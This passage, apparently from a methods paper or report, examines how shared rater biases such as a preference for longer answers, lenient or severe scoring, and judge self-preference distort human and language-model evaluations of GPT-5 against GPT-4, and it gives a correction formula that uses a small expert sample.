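Neither generalisability theory nor the Rasch model can reveal a preference that all raters share. Suppose every expert adds 0.5 logits to GPT-5's answers because they are long. The Rasch equation then contains (output quality + 0.5) for every GPT-5 answer and every rater. A GPT-5 that really was 0.5 logits better would produce the same ratings, so no estimate or misfit check can distinguish the two cases.

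Eckes and Jin (2021) define a severe rater as one who scores too low compared with either a group of raters or benchmark ratings. Only benchmark ratings can show that the whole group is severe. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, all nine language models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. The researchers could see this because they had first fixed the scale using ratings from thousands of people. If they had compared the models only with each other, some would have seemed strict and others lenient.

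### Language models as raters

Adding a different kind of rater can reveal a shared error, if the new raters don't make it too. Language models and people seem to struggle with different judgements. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 summaries and called a judgement hard if the ratings were far from the predictions. For factual consistency with the source article, 74.7% of judgements were hard for the language models and 50.8% for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Language models may be useful as a second opinion on coherence, but they are a doubtful substitute for human fact-checkers.

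Language-model judges are a poor check on human raters' preference for longer answers, because they tend to share it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of these judges, found that people often preferred longer answers. In Hindi, they chose the longer answer in 85.6% of comparisons of relevance. On average, the judges favoured longer answers even more than people did, by 4.7 percentage points. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. If a panel of experts and a language model both prefer GPT-5's longer answers, their agreement is weak evidence that the preference is justified.

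Using many language models doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel. Sunkavalli had 11 models score four sets of English school essays. All 11 scored below the trained human raters on every set, by an average of about 19% of the score range. The two trained humans differed by about 1%. A twelfth model would probably have scored too low as well. Repeating the requests only made each model's biased score more precise.

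The error went in a different direction in the immunotherapy study. The table compares each model's DISCERN scores, which can range from 16 to 80, with the average of the three oncologists. It also shows how many transcripts each model rated adequate on at least three of four criteria, out of the 55 that most of the oncologists judged inadequate.

| Model | Average difference from oncologists | Inadequate transcripts passed |
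|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | −0.90 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.93 | 7 |
| MedGemma 27B | +10.93 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.03 | 43 |

Gemini's 13 extra points would cancel out of a gap between two models if they were constant, but Gemini inflated scores most for the worst transcripts. The published averages imply that the oncologists scored adequate transcripts about 21 points higher than inadequate ones, compared with a difference of 17 points for ChatGPT-5.5 and only 6.5 for Gemini. If GPT-4's answers were like the inadequate transcripts and GPT-5's like the adequate ones, Gemini's scores would not show most of the improvement. The oncologists' average is also an imperfect standard, as Yaslikaya and colleagues acknowledge, because three specialists can share an error.

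A language model may also favour its own answers or those of related models, which is a particular problem if GPT-5 is the judge when it is compared with GPT-4. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that self-preference in judging medical answers varied with length, but not consistently. When judges' own answers were longer than usual, they showed less self-preference on one set of questions but more on a set of medical conversations. Subtracting a fixed amount for self-preference would therefore be unreliable. Using a judge from another company avoids direct self-preference, but not the preference for longer answers, since doubling an answer's length went with a better score on both tasks.

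Researchers who need a language model to score thousands of answers can correct its gap with a smaller expert sample:

corrected gap = judge's gap on all items + (experts' gap − judge's gap) on the sample

Suppose the judge's ratings show a gap of 0.8 on 500 items. On a random sample of 40 of those items, the judge's ratings show a gap of 0.9 and the experts' ratings show 0.5. The corrected gap is 0.8 + (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.4. This correction removes the judge's average preference for GPT-5 relative to the experts, whatever its cause. The standard error has to include the uncertainty from having only 40 items and a few experts. Any preference that the experts share stays in the corrected gap.
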